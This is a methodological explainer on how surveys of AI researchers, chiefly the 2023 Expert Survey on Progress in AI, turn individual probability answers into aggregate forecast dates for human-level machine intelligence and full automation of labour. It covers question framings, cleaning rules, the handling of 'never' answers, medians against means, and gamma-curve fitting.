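# Combining AI researchers' probability estimates into one forecast date

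## What the surveys ask and how the answers become one date

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a recurring questionnaire about when machines will reach certain abilities. AI Impacts, a research organisation, runs it and sends it to people who have recently published at leading AI conferences. The October 2023 edition produced two dates for when machines could outdo people at everything. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reported a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) by 2047 and a 50% chance of "full automation of labor" (FAOL) by 2116. The HLMI question was about all tasks, while the FAOL question was about all occupations.

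Analysts calculated both forecast dates, 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL, from answers to questions that mentioned neither year. About half of the people who got the HLMI question gave probabilities for three set dates, 10, 20 and 40 years ahead (2033, 2043 and 2063). The others got three probabilities and filled in the years. To get 2047, the analysts turned each of 1,714 people's three answers into a curve, merged the curves and read off a single point. The FAOL date depends even more on the calculation. In the version of that question with set dates, the furthest date was 50 years ahead, in 2073, so those respondents' probabilities for 2116 are extrapolated from the shape of the curve that the analysts chose.

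Writers who cite the result tend to leave out this background. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, states that the survey "puts the median at 2047". "Median" is defensible because 2047 is the midpoint of the combined curve, but a reader will easily take it to mean that half the researchers named an earlier year and half a later one. That is a different quantity and generally gives a different year.

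### Probability curves and quantiles

A probability curve gives, for each future year, the probability that an event will have happened by then. Statisticians call it a cumulative distribution function, or CDF. It never falls, because anything that has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2050.

The table shows parts of two such curves, for two invented researchers answering in 2023, and the average of the two.

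| Chance that HLMI has arrived by | 2028 | 2033 | 2038 | 2043 | 2053 | 2063 | 2103 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher A | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% | 60% | 90% |
| Researcher B | 50% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 97% | 99% |
| Average of A and B | 27.5% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 72.5% | 78.5% | 94.5% |

A quantile gives the same information in reverse, as the year by which the probability reaches a given level. Researcher A's 10% year is 2033, the 50% year is 2053 and the 90% year is 2103. If F(t) is the probability that the event has happened within t years, the 50% year comes after t years, where F(t) = 0.5.

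The aggregate date is the year when a group's combined curve reaches 50%, unless another probability is named. If the bottom row is the combined curve, the aggregate date for A and B is 2038, even though A thinks HLMI by then is unlikely and B thinks it very likely. The published 2047 is an aggregate date, as are the 10% dates that Grace and colleagues reported alongside it, 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for FAOL.

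### Two ways to ask for points on the curve

Drawing a whole curve would be too much work for busy people, so ESPAI uses two ways of collecting three points from each person. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) explain both in a preprint of the same paper with a fuller description of the methods.

In the fixed-years framing, respondents estimate how likely a milestone is to be reached within given numbers of years. The 2023 survey used 10, 20 and 50 years, except in the HLMI question, which used 10, 20 and 40. In the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents estimate how many years it will be until there is a small chance (10%), an even chance (50%) and a high chance (90%) that the milestone has been reached.

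Researcher A from the table would answer the first version of the HLMI question with 10%, 30% and 60%, and the second with 10, 30 and 80 years. All of these answers lie on one curve, so a perfectly consistent person would give the same forecast in either version. Real respondents are not this consistent, and in every ESPAI edition up to 2023 the fixed-years framing led to later dates. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, their paper on the first edition, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) found no clear guidance in the forecasting literature on which framing is more accurate, and ESPAI has kept both.

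The fixed-years version can also leave a respondent's 50% year unknown. If someone gives HLMI a 30% chance within 40 years, their answer shows only that their 50% year is after 2063. In the fixed-probabilities version, respondents give that year directly, but they are also asked for the year when the chance reaches 90%, and some of them don't believe it ever will.

The survey software randomly assigned respondents to the two framings in a one-to-one ratio, and each respondent kept the same framing throughout. An analyst therefore cannot compare the same person's answers under both framings. Because the assignment was random, a large gap between the two groups most likely comes from the wording rather than from differences in opinion.

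The odd 40-year horizon in the HLMI question began as a mistake in an earlier edition, and the organisers kept it so that the editions would stay comparable. The 2017 paper lists the fixed years as 10, 25 and 50, but *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up that shares several authors with it, lists 10, 20 and 40 for the 2016 HLMI question. The later ESPAI account of the mistake is consistent with the second list. Assigning a respondent's last probability to year 50 instead of year 40 shifts that person's whole curve later, so it is worth checking the questionnaire before fitting anything.

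### Every task and every occupation

In the survey, HLMI is achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than ...". FAOL is achieved when "all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that machines could be built to do each one better and at lower cost than people. Both definitions exclude work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

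People often overlook that last instruction. The wording rules out economic deployment as a requirement, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes FAOL as requiring deployment as well as capability, which would explain why the FAOL date is so much later. Some respondents may have misread the question in the same way, a possibility that Grace and colleagues raise in the preprint.

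The two events should nearly coincide, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks, and machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. But the two questions differed in wording and context. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so 2047 is a conditional date. The FAOL question came at the end of a series. Respondents first gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then thought of an occupation likely to be among the last to become automatable, and then gave dates for all occupations. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the 69-year gap between the two results.

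Other surveys also use the abbreviation "HLMI", but for easier targets. Zhang and colleagues asked their main sample about "human-level machine intelligence", which arrives when machines collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The ESPAI definition grew out of one used in a 2012 and 2013 survey, reported in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* by Müller and Bostrom (2025, the year of a recent reposting). That definition required a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Other things being equal, an easier target should bring an earlier date, so "HLMI" dates from different surveys are not automatically comparable.

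### Who answered

Five survey rounds matter most here, four of them from ESPAI. The respondents in all five were researchers who had published at major AI venues, mainly the machine learning conferences NeurIPS (called NIPS until 2018) and ICML.

| Survey | Whom the organisers invited | Respondents | Answers behind the main dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | Authors at NIPS and ICML 2015 | 352 | Most respondents on HLMI, a subset on FAOL |
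| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | Authors at ICML and NeurIPS 2018 | 524 | 289 on HLMI |
| ESPAI 2022 | A random half of the 2021 authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 738 | A subset on each question |
| ESPAI 2023 | 2022 authors at six venues | 2,778 | 1,714 on HLMI, 774 on FAOL |
| ESPAI 2024 | Authors at top AI venues | 1,580 | A subset on each question |

The right-hand column matters most when judging a date. In 2023 fewer than two-thirds of the respondents contributed to the HLMI figure and little more than a quarter to the FAOL figure, because the organisers sent each question to a random share of respondents to fit more questions into a short survey. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the methodology, published in October 2025, reports that on average 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it. A random share is still a fair sample of everyone who took part, but it is smaller, so the FAOL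 date carries more sampling error than the 2,778 in the paper's opening line would suggest.

The people who responded may differ from those who did not. The response rate was 21% in 2016 and 15% in 2023, when the invitation kept the topic vague and respondents were offered $50. Grace and colleagues compared groups by background and found no bias large enough to affect the 2023 results much. They also widened the pool from two venues to six that year, and where they checked, the NeurIPS and ICML authors answered much like the full sample.

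The analysis of the 2019 survey left out a larger share of respondents. Of the 524, 214 did not answer the forecasting questions and a few more gave unusable answers, which left 296. Zhang and colleagues also recontacted the people who had answered in 2016 and matched 49 of them to their earlier forecasts. This panel is too small to support firm conclusions, but surveys like this rarely follow the same people over time. Its members got the original ESPAI definition of HLMI rather than the new one given to the main sample.

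AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeated the 2016 survey with almost all of the questions unchanged, and the organisers have kept to that policy since. They have now released the 2024 results in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. The main finding is that expectations have moved earlier again. The 2023 edition remains the natural choice for studying the method, because the preprint and the journal article both explain its analysis at length.

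### From three answers to one year

Between the raw answers and the published date lie five steps. In ESPAI they run as follows.

1. Clean: the analysts repair or remove answers that cannot be points on a probability curve, such as probabilities that fall over time, and choose a number to stand for "never".
2. Fit: for each respondent they find the curve that passes closest to the three points, from a family of curves known as the gamma distribution.
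3. Combine people: they merge the individual curves into one by averaging the respondents' probabilities at each year, as in the bottom row of the table of researchers A and B.
4. Combine framings: they give the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers equal weight in the final curve.
5. Report: they read off the year at which that curve reaches 50%, usually with the 10% year and a band for sampling error.

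Competent analysts could make different choices at each step. The simplest alternative skips the curves and reports a raw median, the middle answer to one survey question. Zhang and colleagues kept the gamma fit but changed the third step. They took the median across respondents of each of the curve's two fitted numbers, shape and scale. Their pre-analysis plan had specified the ESPAI average, but they switched because they had come to think the median was more accurate and less sensitive to outliers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) is devoted to these choices and uses the ESPAI data.

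## Cleaning the answers and handling "never"

ESPAI respondents type their answers into text fields, so the raw data include percentages that fall over time, calendar years where the question asked for a number of years, and words such as "never" and "infinity". Analysts have to handle these answers before fitting any curves. Most of the repairs are routine, but "never" causes problems at every later step.

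### Removing and repairing answers

The analysts removed impossible answers, such as a 50% chance of HLMI within 10 years but a 30% chance within 20. In the preprint on the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues count 196 participants who gave at least one such answer. In the journal article, they give the number as 206 and list the other reasons for removing answers from the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Each answer in the table is one person's set of three points for one milestone.

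| Reason for removal | Answers, 2022 | Answers, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities fall over time | 92 | 555 |
| Probabilities add up to 100%, and the same person gave falling ones elsewhere | 27 | 117 |
| No numeric probability | 6 | 21 |
| No numeric year | 15 | 95 |
| Incomplete | 79 | 568 |
| All answers before removal | 5,218 | 17,793 |

The removals come to about 4% of the answers in 2022 and just under 8% in 2023.

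The second row covers people who seem to have misread the three probabilities as shares to divide among three periods. Such a person might write 50%, 30% and 20%, which the first rule removes because the probabilities fall over time. But the same misreading can produce 10%, 30% and 60%, which looks valid and may be. Researcher A, from the earlier table, would give exactly these figures. So the analysts removed answers that added up to 100% only if the same person had also given falling probabilities elsewhere. Anyone who misread the question but never gave falling probabilities stays in the data, with a curve that puts the event too late. For example, a person who meant 10%, 30% and 60% as shares believes that the chance is 40% by the second date and 100% by the third, but the data record 30% and 60%.

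The analysts repaired other answers by stripping out percent signs and changing "<20" to 20. If someone entered a number between 2000 and 3000 where the question asked for a number of years, they treated it as a calendar year and subtracted 2023, so 2033 became 10. Without this repair, "2033" would place the milestone in the year 4056. The rule also changes the answer of a respondent who meant 2,500 years to 477, but both figures are so far in the future that the 50% date hardly changes.

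Zhang and colleagues had less to clean. Of the 310 people who answered their forecasting questions, they excluded 12 whose probabilities did not rise over time and 2 who had entered unintelligible text. Anyone who copies the first rule should still accept equal probabilities. Answering 0% for every date is coherent, and deleting such answers would remove the most sceptical respondents and make the forecast date earlier.

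Removing the falling answers can't have changed the HLMI date much. They made up about 3% of all answers in 2023. If the HLMI question lost a similar share, restoring them could move the combined probability in 2047 by at most about 1.5 percentage points, whatever those respondents believed. Adamczewski, using the original method, finds that the HLMI curve passes 20% in 2031, 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110. That curve is steep enough that 1.5 points would move the date by at most three years, and probably closer to one. The FAOL curve is much flatter, passing 20% in 2051 and 80% only in 2843, so a handful of answers can shift its date further.

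### How surveys record "never"

In 2023 the ESPAI analysts replaced "never", "infinity" and similar entries in the fixed-probabilities framing with 100,000,000 years. In 2022 they had used the largest number any other respondent gave, so the replacement value depended on one person's answer.

Müller and Bostrom let respondents either pick a year from 2012 to 5000 or tick a box marked "never". Of 170 people, 2 ticked "never" for the 10% year, 7 for the 50% year and 28 (16.5%) for the 90% year. At least 21 of those 28 did not tick it for the 50% year, so their "never" meant only that their probability would stay below 90%, and they could still have thought HLMI as likely as not.

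Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their averages. A mean has to exclude them because "never" has no numerical value, but a median can count them as later than any year, and leaving them out makes it too early. Their published median for the 90% year, 2075, covers only the people who named a year. If all 170 respondents answered, 142 named a year, and the median for the full group is about 60% of the way through those years, sorted from earliest to latest, instead of halfway. Including "never" barely changes the median for the 50% year, which had only 7 such answers.

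Very few people wrote "never" in the 2023 ESPAI question on HLMI. Adamczewski reports that the average raw answer for the 50% year was 1,310 years. A single "never", recorded as a placeholder of 100 million years, would have pushed that average above 50,000, so nobody in that group can have written it. By the same arithmetic, about four people in a group of roughly 860 probably wrote "never" for the 90% year.

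The contrast with Müller and Bostrom's 16.5% may arise partly because their survey had a box for "never", which presented it as a normal answer. The respondents also differed. One of the four groups they polled had attended a conference on the philosophy of AI, and they describe its members as often critical of large claims about easy progress. The share was higher in an older poll that they reprint, from a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, where 50 of 123 people chose "never" when asked for the earliest date at which machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence.

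Some sceptics don't answer at all. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had spoken at the conference on the philosophy of AI, dismissed Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire as biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 non-respondents and got three more replies. None suggested that the missing respondents expected HLMI later, but three replies are too few to be sure.

The fixed-years framing has no place for "never". A respondent who rules an event out can only enter 0% for each date, and so can one who expects it in 2090. For FAOL, Adamczewski's figures show that at least 15% of respondents in this framing gave a 0% chance within 50 years. Any curve that stays at zero until 2073 and rises afterwards fits those answers perfectly, so the fitting procedure determines when it rises, with no help from the respondent. (Answers of exactly 0% or 100% also defeat the geometric mean of odds,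 one of the rules for combining people.)

### Why a gamma curve cannot represent "never"

A gamma curve always climbs to 100%, however slowly, so it cannot level off at 70% to represent a 30% chance that the event never happens. Zhang and colleagues note that their respondents may see some chance of HLMI never arriving. They suspect that the gamma assumption helped make their combined curve steeper, and they advise readers to keep the assumption in mind when interpreting dates far in the future.

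Suppose a respondent gives 20 years for the 10% chance, 50 years for the 50% chance and "never" for the 90% chance. The 2023 placeholder turns the third answer into a 90% chance within 100 million years. ESPAI then fits the curve with the smallest squared errors in probability. That curve runs almost exactly through the first two points and passes 98% by year 150, even though the respondent said the chance would never reach 90%.

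If a respondent writes "never" for all three probabilities, a curve of any ordinary shape stays practically at zero for many thousands of years.

Analysts could avoid the problem by adding a ceiling to each curve. If F(t) is a gamma curve and c is the probability that the event ever happens, then c × F(t) levels off at c. But c is hard to estimate. The ceiling for the respondent above is somewhere between 50% and 90%, and the three answers are not enough to determine where. To use such curves, survey designers would have to ask respondents directly how likely the event is ever to happen.

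### What "never" does to the combined curve

Suppose a share s of respondents give an event practically no chance at any date, and the others give it an average probability of F(t) by date t. The mean probability for the whole group is then (1 − s) × F(t). Since F(t) cannot exceed 1, the combined curve cannot rise above 1 − s, and it reaches 50% only when the others' average reaches 0.5 / (1 − s). At the Dartmouth conference, where about 41% chose "never", the ceiling would be 59%, and the others' average would have to reach 85% before the group reached 50%.

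Ten invented respondents show what this does to a date. Eight of them hold the curve 1 − 2^(−t/20), which reaches 50% after 20 years, 75% after 40 and so on. The other two say never. The mean of probabilities is

0.8 × (1 − 2^(−t/20)),

which equals 0.5 when 2^(−t/20) = 0.375, at about 28 years. It never gets above 80%, so the group has no 90% year. The two sceptics have added eight years to the aggregate date, and an analyst who dropped them, as Müller and Bostrom dropped their "never" answers, would report 20.

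The median of curves also gives 20 years. At every date, two of the ten probabilities are zero and the other eight are equal, so the median is the value those eight share. The result would be the same with four sceptics. With five, the median curve would be half as high and never rise above 50%, and with six it would be zero throughout. So "never" answers don't affect the median until half the people give them, and then it changes abruptly.

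The 2023 FAOL results look much like the example. Adamczewski finds that by 2500 most of the fitted curves make FAOL almost certain, but a substantial minority remain far lower and keep the mean well below the median, so the mean of probabilities does not reach 80% until 2843.

In the preprint, Grace and colleagues state that their analysis was insensitive to the value they chose for "never". The ten respondents' answers show why this is true and when it stops being true. In the next table, the two sceptics have a curve of the same form as the others', but with its 50% point at the placeholder for "never".

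| Placeholder for "never", in years | Mean of probabilities reaches 50% | Mean of probabilities reaches 90% | Average of the ten 50% years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25.4 | 120 | 36 |
| 1,000 | 27.9 | 1,000 | 216 |
| 10,000 | 28.3 | 10,000 | 2,016 |
| 100,000,000 | 28.3 | 100,000,000 | 20,000,016 |

Once the placeholder for "never" is in the thousands, the sceptics' probability for the next few decades is so close to zero that a larger placeholder barely changes it, and the 50% date settles at 28.3 years. If an analyst averages years instead of probabilities, the result keeps rising with the placeholder, because each sceptic adds a tenth of it to the average. The result then depends mostly on the number the analyst picked for "never".

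The third column shows that a published 90% year can depend entirely on the cleaning rule even when the 50% year does not. The eight other respondents contribute at most 80 percentage points, so the group reaches 90% when the sceptics' own curves reach 50%. With a large placeholder, that happens at the placeholder itself. Analysts should rerun the calculation with a second placeholder before reporting a 90% year.

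### The 2022 date moved by a year

AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, which presented the first results of that year's survey, gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2059, 37 years away. The preprint on the 2023 survey gives the 2022 date as 2060, and a footnote attributes the difference to small changes in the code and better data cleaning. The forecast may have moved by less than a year, since the preprint still describes it as 37 years away.

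A one-year revision is small compared with the 13 years by which the HLMI date moved between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, but it matters more for the comparison with 2016, when the date was 2061. The original 2022 date was two years earlier than that, and the revised date is only one year earlier. The revision therefore halved the reported change in researchers' expectations, although no researcher had changed an answer. Anyone comparing editions should process the raw answers from every edition with the same code and cleaning rules.

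## Medians and means of the raw answers

An analyst can summarise a survey without fitting curves by reporting the median answer to each question. Adamczewski tabulates the raw answers to the 2023 ESPAI this way, separately for each framing. In the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents gave a year for each probability.

| Years until | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
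| 10% chance of HLMI | 2 | 5 | 20 | 41 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 7 | 20 | 50 | 1,310 |
| 90% chance of HLMI | 15 | 50 | 100 | 457,000 |
| 10% chance of FAOL | 10 | 40 | 100 | 508,000 |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 20 | 70 | 200 | 784,000 |
| 90% chance of FAOL | 35 | 100 | 500 | 1,010,000 |

In the fixed-years framing, they gave probabilities.

| Probability of | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile | Mean |
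|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI within 10 years | 0% | 10% | 50% | 18.3% |
| HLMI within 20 years | 4% | 30% | 75% | 34.7% |
| HLMI within 40 years | 10% | 50% | 95% | 54.6% |
| FAOL within 10 years | 0% | 0% | 10% | 6.0% |
| FAOL within 20 years | 0% | 2% | 30% | 12.3% |
| FAOL within 50 years | 0% | 10% | 60% | 24.7% |

The raw medians therefore give two 50% dates for HLMI. The first framing gives 20 years, or 2043. In the second, the median probability reaches 50% at the 40-year horizon, or 2063. The published date of 2047 lies between them. For FAOL, the first framing gives 2093, but the second gives no 50% date because the median probability is still 10% in 2073.

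### Why averages of years fail

The mean answer for the 50% year of HLMI was 1,310 years, although 85% of respondents said 50 years or less. Respondents couldn't name a year before the survey but could name one as late as they liked, so extreme answers all made the mean later. Müller and Bostrom gave this explanation for the gap between the overall median (2040) and mean (2081) for the 50% year in their own results. The mean was later than the median in all four groups they polled.

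| Group | Median 50% year | Mean 50% year |
|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 2048 | 2092 |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 2040 | 2073 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 2050 | 2097 |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 2050 | 2072 |
| All | 2040 | 2081 |

The choice between median and mean changes which group looks more sceptical. The most-cited authors' median date for HLMI was ten years later than that of the people at the conferences on artificial general intelligence, but their mean date was a year earlier. Only 29 of the most-cited authors responded, so changing one answer from 2100 to 2500 would have raised the group's mean by about 14 years and left its median the same.

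Averages of years are even less reliable for tracking changes in opinion. Twenty-seven people in the panel that Zhang and colleagues recontacted answered the fixed-probabilities framing of the HLMI question in both 2016 and 2019.

| Years until | Median, 2016 | Median, 2019 | Mean, 2016 | Mean, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 17 | 20 | 75 | 42 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 47 | 40 | 453 | 125 |
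| 90% chance of HLMI | 97 | 100 | 11,315 | 625 |

The panel's median 90% year hardly changed over three years, and a test that uses only the ranks of the changes found no significant difference (p = 0.86). The mean, however, moved more than 10,000 years earlier. About half of the 27 panelists answered 97 years or less in 2016, so at least one of the others must have answered more than 20,000 years to bring that year's mean to 11,315.

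For one of the shorter-term milestones in the same survey, a single answer accounts for nearly all of the mean. Zhang and colleagues asked when AI would routinely prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals. The 20 answers for the 90% year had a median of 45 years and a mean of 3,067. The largest answer, 60,000 years, contributes 3,000 years to the mean. The other 19 average about 70 years.

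The placeholder for "never" inflates averages of years too, as it did for the ten invented respondents. In 2023, about 390 people gave a year by which they saw a 50% chance of FAOL. Three "never" answers, each entered as 100 million years, would account for almost all of the 784,000-year mean.

Using the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the years, reduces the influence of late answers. But a single answer of zero years makes the geometric mean zero, and several milestones in the 2019 survey had at least one such answer.

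Averages of probabilities don't have this problem, because a probability cannot exceed 100%. About 860 people answered the HLMI question in the fixed-years framing, so one person could move the mean by at most 0.12 percentage points. The means in the second table are usable, though they can differ a lot from the medians. For FAOL within 50 years, the mean is 24.7% and the median is 10%, because a minority gave much higher probabilities, including 15% of respondents who gave 60% or more.

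These means also help check the later steps. ESPAI averages the respondents' fitted curves, so for the fixed-years group the average HLMI curve should pass close to 54.6% at 40 years. If it doesn't, the fitted curves don't match the respondents' answers.

### What raw medians do well

A raw median requires no assumptions about the years between a respondent's answers. ESPAI respondents never saw the curves that analysts later drew through their answers. Adamczewski thinks it may be better to use the raw answers for a single question in a single framing, since they show strictly what people said.

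The median also resists outliers. If the person who answered 60,000 years had written 600 or 6 million, the median for the theorem question would still be 45. And it makes no difference whether the analyst works with years from now, calendar years or logarithms, because the same answer stays in the middle. (With an even number of answers, the two middle ones can differ slightly on a log scale.)

One drawback is that people tend to answer in round numbers. When Zhang and colleagues asked 19 people for the 50% year of human-level translation, the first quartile and the median were both 5 years, so at least a quarter of the group gave that answer. When the median falls in such a cluster, it can stay the same while many people change their answers, then jump by several years when a few more do. The HLMI median of 20 years is also a round number, so a small shift in opinion between two surveys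 might not change it.

### The medians may come from different people

The three HLMI medians of 5, 20 and 50 years can come from three different researchers, because the analyst finds the middle answer separately for each probability. Together, they may therefore not match the forecast of a typical researcher. The answers of three more invented researchers show how this can happen.

| Years until | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
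|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher C | **5** | 40 | 200 |
| Researcher D | 2 | **20** | 30 |
| Researcher E | 10 | 15 | **50** |
| Median | 5 | 20 | 50 |

The medians match the real ones from 2023, but none of the three researchers gave that forecast. C is far more uncertain than the median forecast, with 195 years between the 10% and 90% answers, and D is more confident, with only 28 years between them.

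The medians at least stay in order. Each person's 50% year is no earlier than their 10% year, so the median 50% year cannot be earlier than the median 10% year, and the three medians could always lie on some probability curve. "The median expert" is shorthand for these three medians, which describe the middle of the group at three levels of probability.

### Where raw medians fall short

A raw median exists only for the points the organisers asked about. For example, the 2023 HLMI answers contain no median probability for 2053 and no median year for a 25% chance. An analyst could draw a straight line from 30% in 2043 to 50% in 2063 and read off 40% for 2053, but this assumes that the probability rises at a constant rate between those years.

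Raw medians also cannot combine the two framings, because one produces years and the other probabilities. In the 2019 panel, the median 50% date among the 27 people who gave years moved slightly earlier, from 2063 to 2059. Among the other 22, who gave probabilities, the median for HLMI within 40 years fell from 22% to 10%, which points to a later date. Zhang and colleagues had to fit curves to combine these results into one date, which moved from 2062 to 2076, a change that was not statistically significant.

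Comparing surveys is difficult for a similar reason. In the fixed-years framing, the horizons run from the survey date, so the 2016 answers on HLMI refer to 2026, 2036 and 2056, and the 2023 answers refer to 2033, 2043 and 2063, with no year in common. Even within the 2023 survey, the HLMI and FAOL questions have different final years. Answers in the fixed-probabilities framing are easier to compare, because the probabilities stay the same and the analyst only has to add each answer to the survey year.

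### How newer panels report their answers

Two large forecasting projects from 2025 and 2026 report medians as their main results and use fitted distributions to show how widely opinions vary. One is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey that the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. Its 339 experts come from computer science, AI companies, economics and policy. For most quantities, they give 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles.

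*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a central forecast and three ranges for one of its questions, what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030.

| Summary | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the experts' 50th percentiles | 18% | The middle forecast |
| Quartiles of the experts' 50th percentiles | 9% to 30% | Disagreement between experts |
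| Medians of the experts' 25th and 75th percentiles | 9% to 28% | Uncertainty of individual experts |
| 25th to 75th percentile of the pooled distribution | 7.3% to 34.6% | Both together |

The second and third rows look alike but mean different things. A quarter of the experts had a central forecast of 9% or less, while the median expert saw a 25% chance that the share would be 9% or less. Murphy and colleagues warn against reading 9% to 28% as a typical confidence interval. The two ends of that range are medians of separate lists, like the HLMI medians above.

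To get the pooled distribution, they fit a distribution to each expert's answers and average the results. Its variance has two parts:

total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' means.

On the work-hours question, the experts' own uncertainty accounts for 53% of the total variation and disagreement between them for 47%. Across all questions of this kind, the shares are 49% and 51%. A range that reflects only one of these sources therefore leaves out about half of the variation.

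In the other project, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI experts, the general public and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) about AI's effect on the US economy. For their main results, they take the median separately for each percentile, weighting the economists to match the people invited. They treat each person's percentiles as noisy estimates and expect the median to be more accurate. They also publish pooled distributions to show disagreement.

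One of their questions was about economic growth if AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The economists' median forecast for 2025–2029 was 3.3% a year, with a median 10th percentile of 1.2% and a median 90th percentile of 5.5%. The pooled distribution has a 10th percentile of 1.21% and a 90th percentile of 6.42%. It is wider almost entirely because its 90th percentile is higher, which suggests that some economists expected much faster growth than the rest. Karger and colleagues capped growth at 10% to stop a few extreme forecasts from dominating the pooled variance.

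Both projects use means instead of medians when respondents divide 100% among several scenarios, because the medians of such answers need not add up to 100%. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, respondents divided 100% among five possible effects of HLMI on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The published medians are 20%, 27%, 16%, 10% and 2%, which add up to 75%. The means that Müller and Bostrom reported for a similar question add up to 100%.

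In April and May 2026, LEAP also asked its panel to forecast a date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a commercially available system that outperforms top professionals at nearly all non-physical work at no more than five times the cost. This is an easier target than HLMI, which includes physical tasks. The experts first gave the probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then a year, assuming this happens. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the experts' median probability as 80% and their median year as 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave the same median probability and a median year of 2047.

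Asking for the probability separately gives sceptics a place to record their doubts, which the ESPAI questions lack. But it also means 2050 is not the year when the overall chance reaches 50%. Someone who gave exactly the median answers would put the chance by 2050 at 0.8 × 50% = 40%. Their overall chance would reach 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which is around 2057 if it rises steadily between 2050 and 2065. This date is only a rough guide to the group's view, since the 80% and the 2050 may come from different people.

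## Fitting a probability curve to each respondent

To average everyone's probability for 2047, analysts need a figure for each person, including those who gave no answer about that year. They therefore draw a full probability curve through or near each person's three answers.

Zhang and colleagues point out that a full curve also makes a forecast easier to judge later. Someone who gave a high probability that an event would happen by 7 July looks badly wrong if it happens on 14 July. A curve has a probability for every date, so it shows the forecast was nearly right.

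### The gamma curve

ESPAI has used the gamma distribution since its first edition in 2016. A gamma curve has two parameters, the shape k and the scale θ, both greater than zero. The probability that the event has happened within t years is

F(t) = (1 / Γ(k)) × ∫ x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx, with the integral running from 0 to t/θ.

Γ(k) is the same integral taken to infinity, so dividing by it makes the curve approach 100%. Excel's GAMMA.DIST and R's pgamma both calculate F(t) for a given shape and scale.

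The scale, θ, stretches the time axis, so doubling it doubles the number of years the curve takes to reach each probability. The shape controls how slowly the curve starts and how long it takes to level off. With a shape of 1, the event has the same chance of happening each year until it occurs. With a larger shape, that yearly chance starts near zero and rises towards a limit, and with a smaller one it starts high and falls. If the shape is a whole number, the curve describes the wait for that many steps in a row, each taking θ years on average.

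The five curves in this table all reach 50% after 20 years.

| Shape | Scale | Years to 10% | Years to 50% | Years to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87.9 | 0.7 | 20 | 119 |
| 1 | 28.9 | 3.0 | 20 | 66 |
| 1.5 | 16.9 | 4.9 | 20 | 53 |
| 2 | 11.9 | 6.3 | 20 | 46 |
| 4 | 5.4 | 9.5 | 20 | 36 |

To choose a curve for one respondent, the analysts use least squares. Every answer is a pair, a number of years tᵢ and a probability pᵢ, whichever framing it came from. The computer searches for the shape and scale that minimise

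(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))².

This sum is the loss function, which measures how poorly the curve fits. Grace and colleagues used it for the 2016 survey, and Zhang and colleagues ran the same search in 2019 with R's general-purpose optimiser, optim. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), a survey of people at AI conferences about five scenarios, also adopted the method from ESPAI.

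Suppose a respondent gives 5, 20 and 50 years for the 10%, 50% and 90% chances of HLMI, which were the median answers in 2023. A gamma curve with shape 1.5 and scale 16.9 gives about 10%, 50% and 88% at those years, and the squared errors add up to 0.00025. The search would choose a shape of about 1.6 and a scale of about 15.5, which give 9.4%, 50.3% and 89.5%. This lowers the sum to about 0.00007 by spreading the error over all three answers, though both curves match the answers closely.

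### Why two parameters cannot match three answers

The example works because the answers happen to suit a gamma curve. Changing the scale multiplies all of a person's years by the same factor, so the ratio between any two of them depends only on the shape. With a shape of 1.5, the 50% year is about 4 times as far away as the 10% year, and the 90% year is about 2.6 times as far away as the 50% year. Answers of 5 and 20 years for the first two points require a shape close to 1.5, and the gamma curve through them reaches 90% after about 53 years, close to the respondent's answer of 50. If the third answer had been 30 or 200, no gamma curve could have passed through all three points.

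Other families with two parameters have the same limitation. Two answers settle both parameters, and the third answer fits only by luck.

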